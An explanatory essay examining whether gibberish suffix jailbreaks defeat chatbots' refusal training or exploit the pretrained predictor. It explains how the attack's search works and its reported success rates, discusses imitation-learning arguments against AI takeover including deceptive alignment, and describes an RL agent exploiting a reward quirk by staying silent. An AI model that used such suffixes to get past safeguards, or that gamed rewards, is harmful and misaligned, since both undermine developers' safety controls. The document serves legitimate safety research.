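# Do gibberish suffix attacks exploit a language model's pretraining or its safety training?

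## What a suffix attack is, and two readings of why it works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually refuse to help with crime or violence. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and three other institutions published an automatic way around those refusals, called a suffix attack. A computer search builds a short string of near-gibberish piece by piece, and the attacker adds it to the end of the otherwise unchanged request. The chatbot then answers the request.

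One explanation for why suffix attacks work is a flaw in the training that taught the chatbot to refuse. The other is a deeper flaw in the model's basic ability to continue a text as a person would. The difference matters for a wider argument in AI safety, which holds that a system trained to imitate people will stay within the limits of what people do. That argument is somewhat weaker if a few odd characters can disrupt the imitation itself, but it may be unaffected if they only disable the refusals.

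### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A chatbot conversation is a single sequence, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The chatbot's answer is the model's predicted continuation of that sequence.

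A language model is first trained only to predict text. Developers take an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model family whose whole training process is public, reports as many as 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage alone. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may write one, or it may write four more requests for soup recipes, as if it were halfway down a forum page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully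 and safely.

(The term "base model" is less clean than it used to be. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data into a later stage of Olmo 3's base training, so a recent base model may already have seen a good deal of chat-like text.)

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues documents into one that answers requests. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI, people first wrote examples of good answers, which the developers used to train the model. People then ranked alternative outputs, and the developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the first step uses the same next-token training as before, but on requests paired with responses. Tuning therefore continues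 to adjust the same weights rather than replacing the predictor with a different kind of model.

Refusal training uses the same methods on a different set of examples. For Llama 2-Chat, the tuned version of Llama 2, Meta asked annotators to write prompts that might draw out unsafe behaviour, then write the response the model ought to give. After a few thousand demonstrations, the team switched to human comparisons between outputs. In one experiment on the amount of safety data, the full safety set had about 100,000 samples, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness. The annotators tried tactics a person might think of, including role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English.

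Safety training works well on plain requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and tuned versions of the smallest Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 judging the output. The base model produced harmful content 68.6% of the time and the tuned model never did. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final instruction-tuned one on one benchmark, and from 35.4% to 9.8% on another. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their base rates can't be compared directly. Both show that a model with no dedicated refusal training will often comply with a plain harmful request.

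### What the attack optimises

The 2023 attack comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker picks a target string and looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with those words. If the request is for a tutorial on hotwiring a car, the example Kolter (2023) used when presenting the work in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the target is something like "Sure, here's how to hotwire a car". The attacker does not try to make the model produce any particular tutorial after that opening.

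Write $x_{1:n}$ for everything the model has in front of it (the chat markers, the request and the suffix) and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target string. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative log probability of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

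The loss is a sum of one term per target token, each calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place. If the model gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of about 0.35 and the loss is about 1.05. If the model gives the opening "Sure" a probability of 0.001, that token alone adds about 6.9 to the loss, however likely the rest are. For a model that starts its refusals with "I cannot", most of the loss to be reduced comes from the first few target tokens. An automated search then makes small changes to the suffix and keeps those that lower the loss.

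This formula measures the probability of one string of words. It doesn't reward a suffix for making sense, which is why the results look like gibberish. It also has no term for harm or refusal, so a suffix can score well through any change inside the model that makes that string more probable.

Zou and colleagues chose this target because the obvious alternatives have problems. A complete harmful answer is a poor target because a request has many acceptable answers, the model may be very unlikely to write the attacker's version, and a suffix fitted to that version would not work for the next request. The target restates the request because, with "Sure" alone, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject and makes the model agree to do something harmless.

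### Why the rest of the answer follows

Controlling one opening sentence is enough partly because of what the base model learned in pretraining. On the web, a person who has written "Sure, here's how to" nearly always goes on to say how. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) make this point in *Jailbroken* about a related trick, in which the user tells the chatbot to start with a cheerful phrase. A refusal after such a phrase would be very unlikely in the pretraining data, so the model goes on to answer.

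The rest of the explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers, using the KL divergence, which here measures how badly the base model predicts the tuned model's next token. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers made the Llama 2 base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to tuned models, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

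Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* for why refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They measured the probability two Llama base models gave to each successive token of a refusal and of a harmful answer, and in both cases it rose steeply after the opening and stayed high. A base model given "I cannot" can already finish the refusal, so training changes the later tokens little and mostly affects the first few. Their theorem describes an idealised case, because it assumes the model becomes almost certain of each later token, whereas the measured probabilities are nearer to one half. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out two more mundane causes: people tend to say no at the start of a reply, and common training methods penalise a tuned model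 for drifting far from its starting point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as concentrated on the first few output tokens.

A remark by Kolter, one of the attack's inventors, does not quite fit this explanation. An attacker can also insert a compliant first sentence as though the assistant had already written it, but Kolter said that getting the model to generate the sentence itself is much more effective. He gave no figures. If he is right, the suffix does more than produce the first words. This is possible, since the suffix stays in the sequence while the model writes the rest of its response.

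### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues attacked two tuned models directly, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna is an open chatbot made by training the first LLaMA model on around 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna*. It presumably learned any refusals it gives from ChatGPT's.

| Test | What counted as success | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
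| One exact harmful string | Model outputs the string word for word | 88% | 57% |
| One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | Reasonable attempt to comply | 100% | 88% |
| The same suffix, 100 unseen requests | Reasonable attempt to comply | 98% | 84% |

These are attack success rates, the share of attempts that produced the intended output, and the rows measure rather different things. In the exact-string test, the searched tokens were the user's whole message, with no request before them, and the model had to reproduce a sentence averaging 16 tokens without an error. In the other two rows, deciding what counted as a reasonable attempt could take human judgement, and wrong or useless instructions could still pass.

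Both models are old now. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots of the time, and *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2025) reports high success rates for suffix search on newer open models, though there the suffixes were meant to draw out believable false answers.

### Two readings

According to the refusal reading, suffix attacks show only that refusal training fails on inputs it never covered. Wei and colleagues call the general problem "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied range of text than safety training, so a model can competently handle some inputs it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64 and answered them, very likely because nobody had trained it to refuse requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement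 Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for more recent models. Kolter says the harmful knowledge is still there and the developers have "plastered over it".

Applied to suffixes, the argument is that the base model would have answered the request, and tuning added a habit of opening with a refusal, learned from prompts that people wrote. An optimised gibberish suffix makes the prompt an off-distribution input for that training (an input of a kind that was rare or absent in it), so the habit isn't triggered and the older behaviour returns. The web is full of people explaining how to do things they shouldn't, so the answer falls within the human range, meaning the responses that some human author might plausibly give in the same context. The universal suffix is good evidence for this view. One string worked on 84 of 100 unseen requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Kolter notes that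 each answer suited its own request, which would be unlikely if the suffix had merely disrupted the model's predictions.

The Base64 comparison is loose, though, because Base64 hides the request, while a suffix adds noise after a request that stays in plain English. A model trained to refuse should still recognise that request, so the refusal reading is correct only if refusal is fragile enough for the right noise to switch it off.

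The predictor reading holds that suffix attacks show the pretrained predictor itself departing from human behaviour. A person reading a request followed by twenty meaningless fragments might ignore the fragments or ask what they mean, but would not refuse after one meaningless string and eagerly agree after another. The model does, so its probabilities depend on something in the text that human authors do not respond to. Even if people sometimes write such answers, an imitator has to give them in the contexts where people would, and here the model does not. On this view, refusal training only makes the fault visible, because a refusal that turns into compliance is easy to notice. The exact-string results support this reading best. Switching off refusals does not by itself lead a model to write one particular sentence out of all the sentences it could write, so the searched tokens must have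 steered it there.

Kolter leans this way when he explains why suffixes carry over from one model to another. He hypothesizes that pretraining data contains patterns that mean nothing to people but help prediction, and that odd strings acquire a meaning for the model through these patterns. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present evidence of something similar in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a search to rewrite short arithmetic problems as near-gibberish, then asked ordinary questions about them. The base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which had no alignment training, still answered 38% and 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% and 87% on the original wording.

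I would not lean too hard on that result, however.

The rewritten problems keep many of their original words and numbers, and Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from what remains. A patient person could do some of that too. Attack strings can also contain some meaning. Zou and colleagues show a fragment of one that reads roughly as an instruction to restate the request and begin with an affirmation. If the attacks work because of garbled instructions like this, a human reader might follow them as well, which would weaken the case that the models are departing from human behaviour.

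Attacking a tuned model cannot show which reading is right, because its weights combine pretraining and refusal training. The loss falls whether the suffix weakens the refusal, so that the model complies as its base model would, or directly raises the probability of the target string, which it would also do in a model never trained to refuse. A success rate of 84% does not distinguish between these effects. Comparing the two models in the table does not help much. The attack did better on Vicuna, whose refusals were probably learned from another model's outputs, than on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had dedicated safety training, as we would expect if the suffix works by weakening refusals. But the two also differ in their base models and in the rest of their tuning, and both had learned to refuse, so neither can show what the same kind of search would do to a model that had not.

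## What an imitation guarantee says about text no human would write

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very capable imitator of people is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No person has ever gained total control, and very few who did would accept extinction. On both counts, such a system would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts such a disaster should carefully justify every step of the argument.

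*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, but Grilo (2024) had linked to a draft on an online forum in April 2024. One commenter there objected that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so there is no evidence about what people would do with that ability. Another pointed out that some people do want humanity to die out, and a system could imitate them. A defender replied that the leading models imitate people in general, few of whom would kill everyone even if they could. So the argument depends partly on what humans are able to do and partly on what most of them want. A suffix attack could undermine one of these premises without affecting the other.

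### The six objections

The draft answers six objections, and the abstract of the published article lists the same six.

| Objection | What would go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Director | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part that chooses seizes resources in order to predict better | That part has only ever affected a short computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world |
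| Cartesian Demon | The predictor suspects that unseen intelligent beings broadcast its data, and copies the "mistakes" they plant | A simpler hypothesis explains the same data without the beings |
| Simplicity of Optimality | "Do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so the system learns the simpler one | People never act optimally in that sense, and a capable learner can see the difference |
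| Character Destiny | The system comes to treat its own text as the story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story | A human author's story contains no plan that would work in the real world |
| Rational Subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which then plans to take control | The planner only returns a plan, and nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive Alignment | A hidden agent imitates well during training and pursues its own goal later | The agent adds nothing to accuracy, so training wears it away |

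Most of these are about something inside the system that pursues its own goal, and none is about an input someone built to make the imitation fail. In a suffix attack, the attacker has the goal and does all the optimising from outside the system.

The Character Destiny objection comes closest to the case of a gibberish suffix, because Cohen and Hutter allow that someone might arrange the context on purpose. They answer that the system would then write what a human author would write, and no human author can write a working plan for taking over the world. This is a good answer when a person could have written the arranged context, such as the first page of a novel. But it assumes that the system is still imitating a human author, and a gibberish suffix puts that in doubt. The Cartesian Demon objection involves well-timed outputs that resemble no human behaviour, but a strange hypothesis about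 where the training data came from causes them.

The third objection comes from a short post by David Krueger, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, which is closer to the present problem than the summary in the table. Krueger worries that a learner will recover the process behind human decisions only roughly. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the imitator infers the same kind of planning with no limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced learner will correct an explanation that is slightly wrong. That works wherever the data fit one explanation better than the other, but almost no training data shows how a person answers a request followed by one particular string of twenty meaningless fragments.

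### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to calling language models imitators. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list could have started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads the page from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the number, which is far harder. Human errors are also harder to predict than to make, because the predictor has to work out which slip a particular person will make. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it ended up thinking the way humans do.

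Several readers thought the post's conclusion went beyond its argument. One wrote that the post establishes only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. They also denied that "being a human" is a task capped at human ability, since cleverer people do it better. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a parallel with the brain, which on one theory in neuroscience also organises itself by constantly predicting its next sense data. The difficulty of a perfect score is also weak evidence about a system that is nowhere near one. Yudkowsky's defenders fall back on the more modest claim that the training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, which even the critics mostly accept.

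The modest claim is compatible with a limit on outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a system which predicts humans can produce things that no human in its data would have produced, because it may predict that more capable humans will exist. As long as the system is predicting humans, it still cannot produce what no conceivable human could.

Yudkowsky's post came out a few months before the 2023 attack and does not discuss hostile inputs, so it bears on them only indirectly. If a model produces human-like text by a process unlike human thought, the two processes need to agree only on the kinds of text that training covers, and they may differ elsewhere. The same is true of a model that has learned a close but imperfect copy of human thought.

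### What the training bounds

Training does provide a guarantee of a sort, and it is easy to write down. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of what comes next in human text after a context $x$, and $q(\cdot \mid x)$ the model's prediction. The KL divergence between them in that context is

$$D(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, $D(x)$ is measured in nats. The model's average loss on human text equals the unpredictability of the text plus the average of $D(x)$, weighted by how often each context occurs. Developers cannot change the first term, so they can lower the loss only by lowering the second. The average divergence of a very well trained model is therefore at most some small $\epsilon$.

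Now take any set of contexts $S$ that together make up a share $\delta$ of human text. Divergence is never negative, so the contexts in $S$ cannot contribute more than the whole average:

$$\sum_{x \in S} p(x) D(x) \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{average of } D \text{ over } S \le \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\epsilon$ is 0.1 nats. The average divergence over any half of human text can then be at most 0.2 nats, which is a real constraint. For the oddest one per cent the limit is 10 nats, which would allow the model to give a probability of 1 in 22,000 to a word that a person was certain to write. For a set of contexts with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the limit is $10^{11}$ nats, whereas giving the person's certain next word a probability of one in a billion would produce a divergence of only about 21 nats. Failing that badly in every one of these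 contexts would raise the model's average loss by about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ nats. No developer would notice, and training would do almost nothing to correct it.

There could be many such contexts. Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, and the model's training text contained at most 2 trillion of them, or roughly one in $10^{78}$.

The calculation shows only that a low average loss is no reason to expect a model to stay human-like after an optimised suffix. The model may still do so. A neural network does not learn each string separately, and it can handle new sentences because what it learns from ordinary text carries over to text it has never seen. The web also contains junk, such as corrupted files and encoded data, so the training data includes some gibberish.

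The average is more reassuring for ordinary use, because ordinary contexts resemble the training text. But a model that writes at length creates its own contexts, which may be less familiar. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an older result about this. If an imitator makes errors at a rate $r$ in situations the human would reach, its errors over $T$ steps can add up to as much as $T^2 r$, because each mistake can lead it somewhere less familiar. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. This drift is accidental, whereas an attacker uses a suffix search to find contexts where the model's predictions suit the attack.

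### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version that training reduces, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over what humans write, so it heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to something a person writes. The penalty for giving some probability to text no person would write is small, because that text never appears in the average and the penalty comes only from the probability taken away from everything else. The reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages over what the model writes, and it becomes infinite if the model ever writes something humans never would. For a safety argument, we would want the reverse version to be small.

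Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in Proposition 1 of *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a system can be close to a model that imitates a human without being close to the human. If a trusted human never performs a certain action and the model performs it 5% of the time, the divergence from human to model is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats, so the model looks like a close imitation. But the divergence from model to human is infinite. A second system trained to stay close to the model can therefore copy it exactly, at a divergence of zero, and still be infinitely far from the human.

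The imitation guarantee is an average over contexts, so it leaves a model's behavior in rare contexts almost unconstrained. Because of the direction of the divergence, a good predictor can give a small but real probability to outputs no human would write, even in common contexts.

### When something optimises against the imitator

Theorem 1, the main result of the same paper, describes what happens when an optimiser exploits those small probabilities. (A peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, appeared at a conference in 2025.) When developers tune a model by reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for drifting from the base model makes the result a reweighted version of that base model. Developers hope the base model's humanlike behaviour will restrain the optimiser. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised case in which the base model is a perfect Bayesian imitator,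 written $\xi$. It assigns a weight to every computable model of human behaviour, initially favouring shorter programs, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each model has predicted the data.

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $U$ the reward the optimiser is pursuing, and $v$ any score short of the best achievable. The theorem states that once $E$ occurs there is a policy $\pi$ that scores above $v$ and stays close to the imitator. Apart from a constant factor for units,

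$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \lesssim c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $v\xi$ is the chosen score multiplied by the probability the imitator gives to the history so far, and $c$ is a small constant. If everything $K$ measures is simple, near-optimal behaviour requires little departure from the imitator, however safely the humans behaved.

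The proof pairs every model of human behaviour with a second model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the reward. The second model needs only a few extra instructions. If they add 20 bits to the program, it starts with about a millionth of the first model's weight. Since $E$ has never happened, the two models have always made the same predictions, and no amount of data from before $E$ can change the ratio between their weights. The imitator therefore always assigns a probability of about one in a million to people pursuing the reward after $E$, and an optimiser that acts on that possibility incurs a penalty of at most about 14 nats.

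More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and it matters only because the simplest event that has not yet happened gradually becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no dataset contains.

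They also ran an experiment on a real base model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing either. Most of the budget was used at the beginning, and staying silent after that used very little. With only 10 nats, the agent still used almost its whole budget moving toward silence. A judge model rated the unmodified base model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger.

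A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human-written teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, this behaviour is more probable under Mixtral than in human writing. But they did not measure how often people write such conversations, and training favoured silence because of a quirk in the reward. The experiment supports the idea that an optimiser can find simple, inhuman behaviour in a base model, but it does not support the theorem's further premise that near-optimal behaviour is simple.

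Like the agent in Theorem 1, a suffix search relies on situations the data never covered and uses optimisation to find a response that ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce. But the agent chooses the outputs, so it will carry out the inhuman behaviour even if the imitator still gives that behaviour a probability of one in a million. An attacker with a suffix chooses only the input, so the attack works only if the model's own, unadjusted probabilities come to favour the target.

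Theorem 1 does not show that any such input exists. If anything, an ideal Bayesian imitator should become less certain after nonsense and spread its probability over many continuations. So if a gibberish string makes a base model write a chosen sentence with high probability, the model has a flaw that the theorem does not predict. The theorem is also weak for individual strings. Specifying 20 randomly chosen tokens takes about 300 bits, so the guaranteed weight for "behave differently after this exact string" may be as low as $2^{-300}$. "Behave differently after any meaningless string" is much simpler, but meaningless strings in general are not unprecedented.

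### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed an imitator that handles unfamiliar situations differently. It keeps all the models of the person it is imitating that are still reasonably plausible given the evidence. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the person.

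For example, suppose three models of a human respondent fit all the ordinary data equally well but predict different responses to a harmful request followed by gibberish. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Refuse | Ask what it means | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average, as in ordinary Bayesian prediction | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
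| Minimum, as in the cautious imitator | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Ordinary prediction complies 11% of the time because one of the three models predicts that a person might comply. The cautious imitator complies on its own only 1% of the time. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.29, so in the other 71% of cases it defers to the person, who can read the gibberish and decide what to do. On a plain request, where the models agree, it would seldom defer.

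This fixes the problem with the direction of the divergence. As long as one of the plausible models is the true one, the cautious imitator acting alone is never more likely to take an action than the person is, so it never does anything the person would never do. The guarantee also holds across a very broad class of environments, including ones that keep producing situations nobody has seen, so in principle it covers a user who types nonsense. The results about whole sequences of events also require the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

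The imitator may not have to ask for help very often. In a toy example, it stood in for a travel agent with three fussy clients and considered about half a million models of the agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the expected sum of these cubes is finite, so asking becomes rarer over time. But with the toy example's settings, their upper bound on that sum is above $10^{42}$.

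The bigger problem is that the guarantee assumes the true model of the person is among those the imitator considers. That is a lot to assume for a real human, since the model must cover the person's reaction to every kind of nonsense, and Cohen and colleagues call it infeasible in many contexts. Nobody knows how to compute the method at the scale of a language model either, and today's chatbots have no comparable guarantee. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

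### What a person would do with gibberish

The cautious imitator can always find out what the person would do. For a model trained on web text, "what a human would do after this string" is harder to determine, because the phrase has at least two meanings.

A guarantee that a model imitates humans might mean that it answers as a person would on receiving the message. This standard applies even to a string nobody has ever written, since anyone could show the string to people and record their replies. The guarantee might instead mean that the model predicts what comes next in documents that contain the string. Pretraining teaches a model to do this, but if no document contains the string, there is no fact to learn. If some documents do contain it, the prediction depends heavily on the surrounding text. A published attack suffix may appear mostly in articles about attacks, perhaps next to an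 example of a chatbot complying. A good predictor might then predict compliance because that is what such pages contain, even though the string would not persuade a person.

A safety argument based on imitation needs the model to reply as a person would, but training teaches it to predict what text comes next. The two mostly agree on normal text, because much of what follows people's messages is other people's replies. An optimised suffix can make them differ.

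When an attack succeeds, it therefore helps to ask separately whether some person would write this answer to this request, and whether the added string would be what changed that person's mind. For a hotwiring tutorial, the answer is probably yes to the first and no to the second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that we should expect a model trained on human text to absorb malicious human behaviour along with everything else, and that prompts tend to evoke a particular kind of person. Harmful output alone therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped writing as a human might, though the string that triggered the output can still be one that wouldn't sway any person.

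Whether an input is inhuman is partly a matter of degree, at least for images, which researchers have tested on people in comparable experiments. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people nonsense pictures that an image-recognition network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. People guessed the network's label from two options correctly 74% of the time, when chance was 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the network about 10% of the time, when chance was 2%. In a new experiment with four similar-looking options, they matched it 28.5% of the time, when chance was 25%.

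Those pictures were visibly odd, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made only slight changes to ordinary photographs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People leaned toward the version the networks favoured by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. So people respond a little to patterns that look like noise, but this was a slight lean in a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently call an elephant a clock. None of these studies tested text, and a small bias in vision is weak evidence that a string of fragments would make anyone give detailed help with a request they would otherwise refuse.

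An inhuman trigger and an inhuman output weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument in different ways. If a suffix can only move a model from one kind of human answer to another, the model still cannot do what no human could, so the part of the argument about ability still holds. The part about motives is weaker. Most people would not want a catastrophe, but that is less reassuring if an attacker can choose which people the model imitates. An output beyond any human's ability would be worse, because it would undermine the part about ability as well. Suffix attacks of the 2023 kind are poorly suited to producing such an output, because the attacker has to write the target string before the search begins, so the search can only target words that a person has already thought of.

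## How to separate the predictor's share from the share of refusal training

A suffix that makes a chatbot comply may have changed the probabilities the underlying predictor assigns to what comes next, cancelled what refusal training added, or done some of both. The usual tuning method has a simple mathematical solution that researchers can, in principle, use to measure the two effects separately.

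### The tuned model as a reweighted base model

When developers tune a model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward good answers and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $b$ for the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution that maximises

$$\sum_y \mathrm{tuned}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; b \sum_y \mathrm{tuned}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\mathrm{tuned}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{base}(y \mid x)}$$

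The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over what the tuned model writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the solution in full, but it takes only a few lines. Multiply each base probability by $\exp(r/b)$, then divide by the sum of all these products, $Z(x)$, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathrm{base}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{b}\right)$$

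With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$b \log Z(x) \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{tuned} \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Tuning cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best tuned model is therefore $\pi^*$, the base model with every answer reweighted according to its reward.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this kind of tuning as an update on evidence. The base model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the reward acts as the evidence. An answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero probability however high its reward, so in this ideal case tuning only redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give.

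Now suppose that every answer either complies or refuses. Dividing the total probability of compliance by the total probability of refusal cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\text{tuned odds of complying} = \text{base odds of complying} \times F(x)$$

Here $F(x)$, the refusal factor, is the average of $\exp(r/b)$ over the compliant answers the base model would write, divided by the same average over its refusals. If refusals get a much higher reward than compliant answers, $F(x)$ is close to zero.

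### A worked example

In an invented example, a base model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, so its odds of complying are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The tuned model complies one time in a million, which makes the refusal factor about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. An attacker finds a suffix that raises the tuned model's compliance to 25%, or odds of 0.33. Several combinations of base odds and refusal factor would produce that result.

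| | No suffix | Suffix: refusal training has failed | Suffix: the predictor has been driven | Suffix: a mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base compliance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.999993 | 0.90 |
| Base odds | 0.43 | 0.43 | about 140,000 | 9 |
| Refusal factor | $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.78 | $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.037 |
| Tuned odds | $10^{-6}$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tuned compliance | $10^{-6}$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

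The tuned model's behavior looks the same in all three attacks, so a researcher has to run the suffix on the base model too to tell them apart. If the base model still complies about 30% of the time, refusal training has failed. If it now complies almost always, the suffix has made the predictor so likely to comply that refusal training, though as strong as before, can't prevent it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor's share of the effect can be measured. The attack raised the logarithm of the tuned odds by 12.7. In the mixed case, 3.0 of that came from the base model and 9.7 from the refusal factor, so the predictor accounted for about a quarter of the effect.

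A few hundred answers are too few to measure a rate of one in a million. When Qi and colleagues found no harmful output from a tuned Llama 2 model on 330 instructions, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1%. But if a model's weights are public, researchers can calculate the probability of a target string directly, however small it is. They need four of these probabilities, for the base and tuned models with and without the suffix.

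### What each reading predicts

If gibberish suffixes work by removing refusal, a suffix found by attacking a tuned model should have little effect on its base model. Searching for a suffix directly on a model that has no refusals should also achieve little beyond the natural baseline, since there is no refusal to remove. If the suffixes instead exploit the predictor learned in pretraining, both the transferred suffix and the direct search should work.

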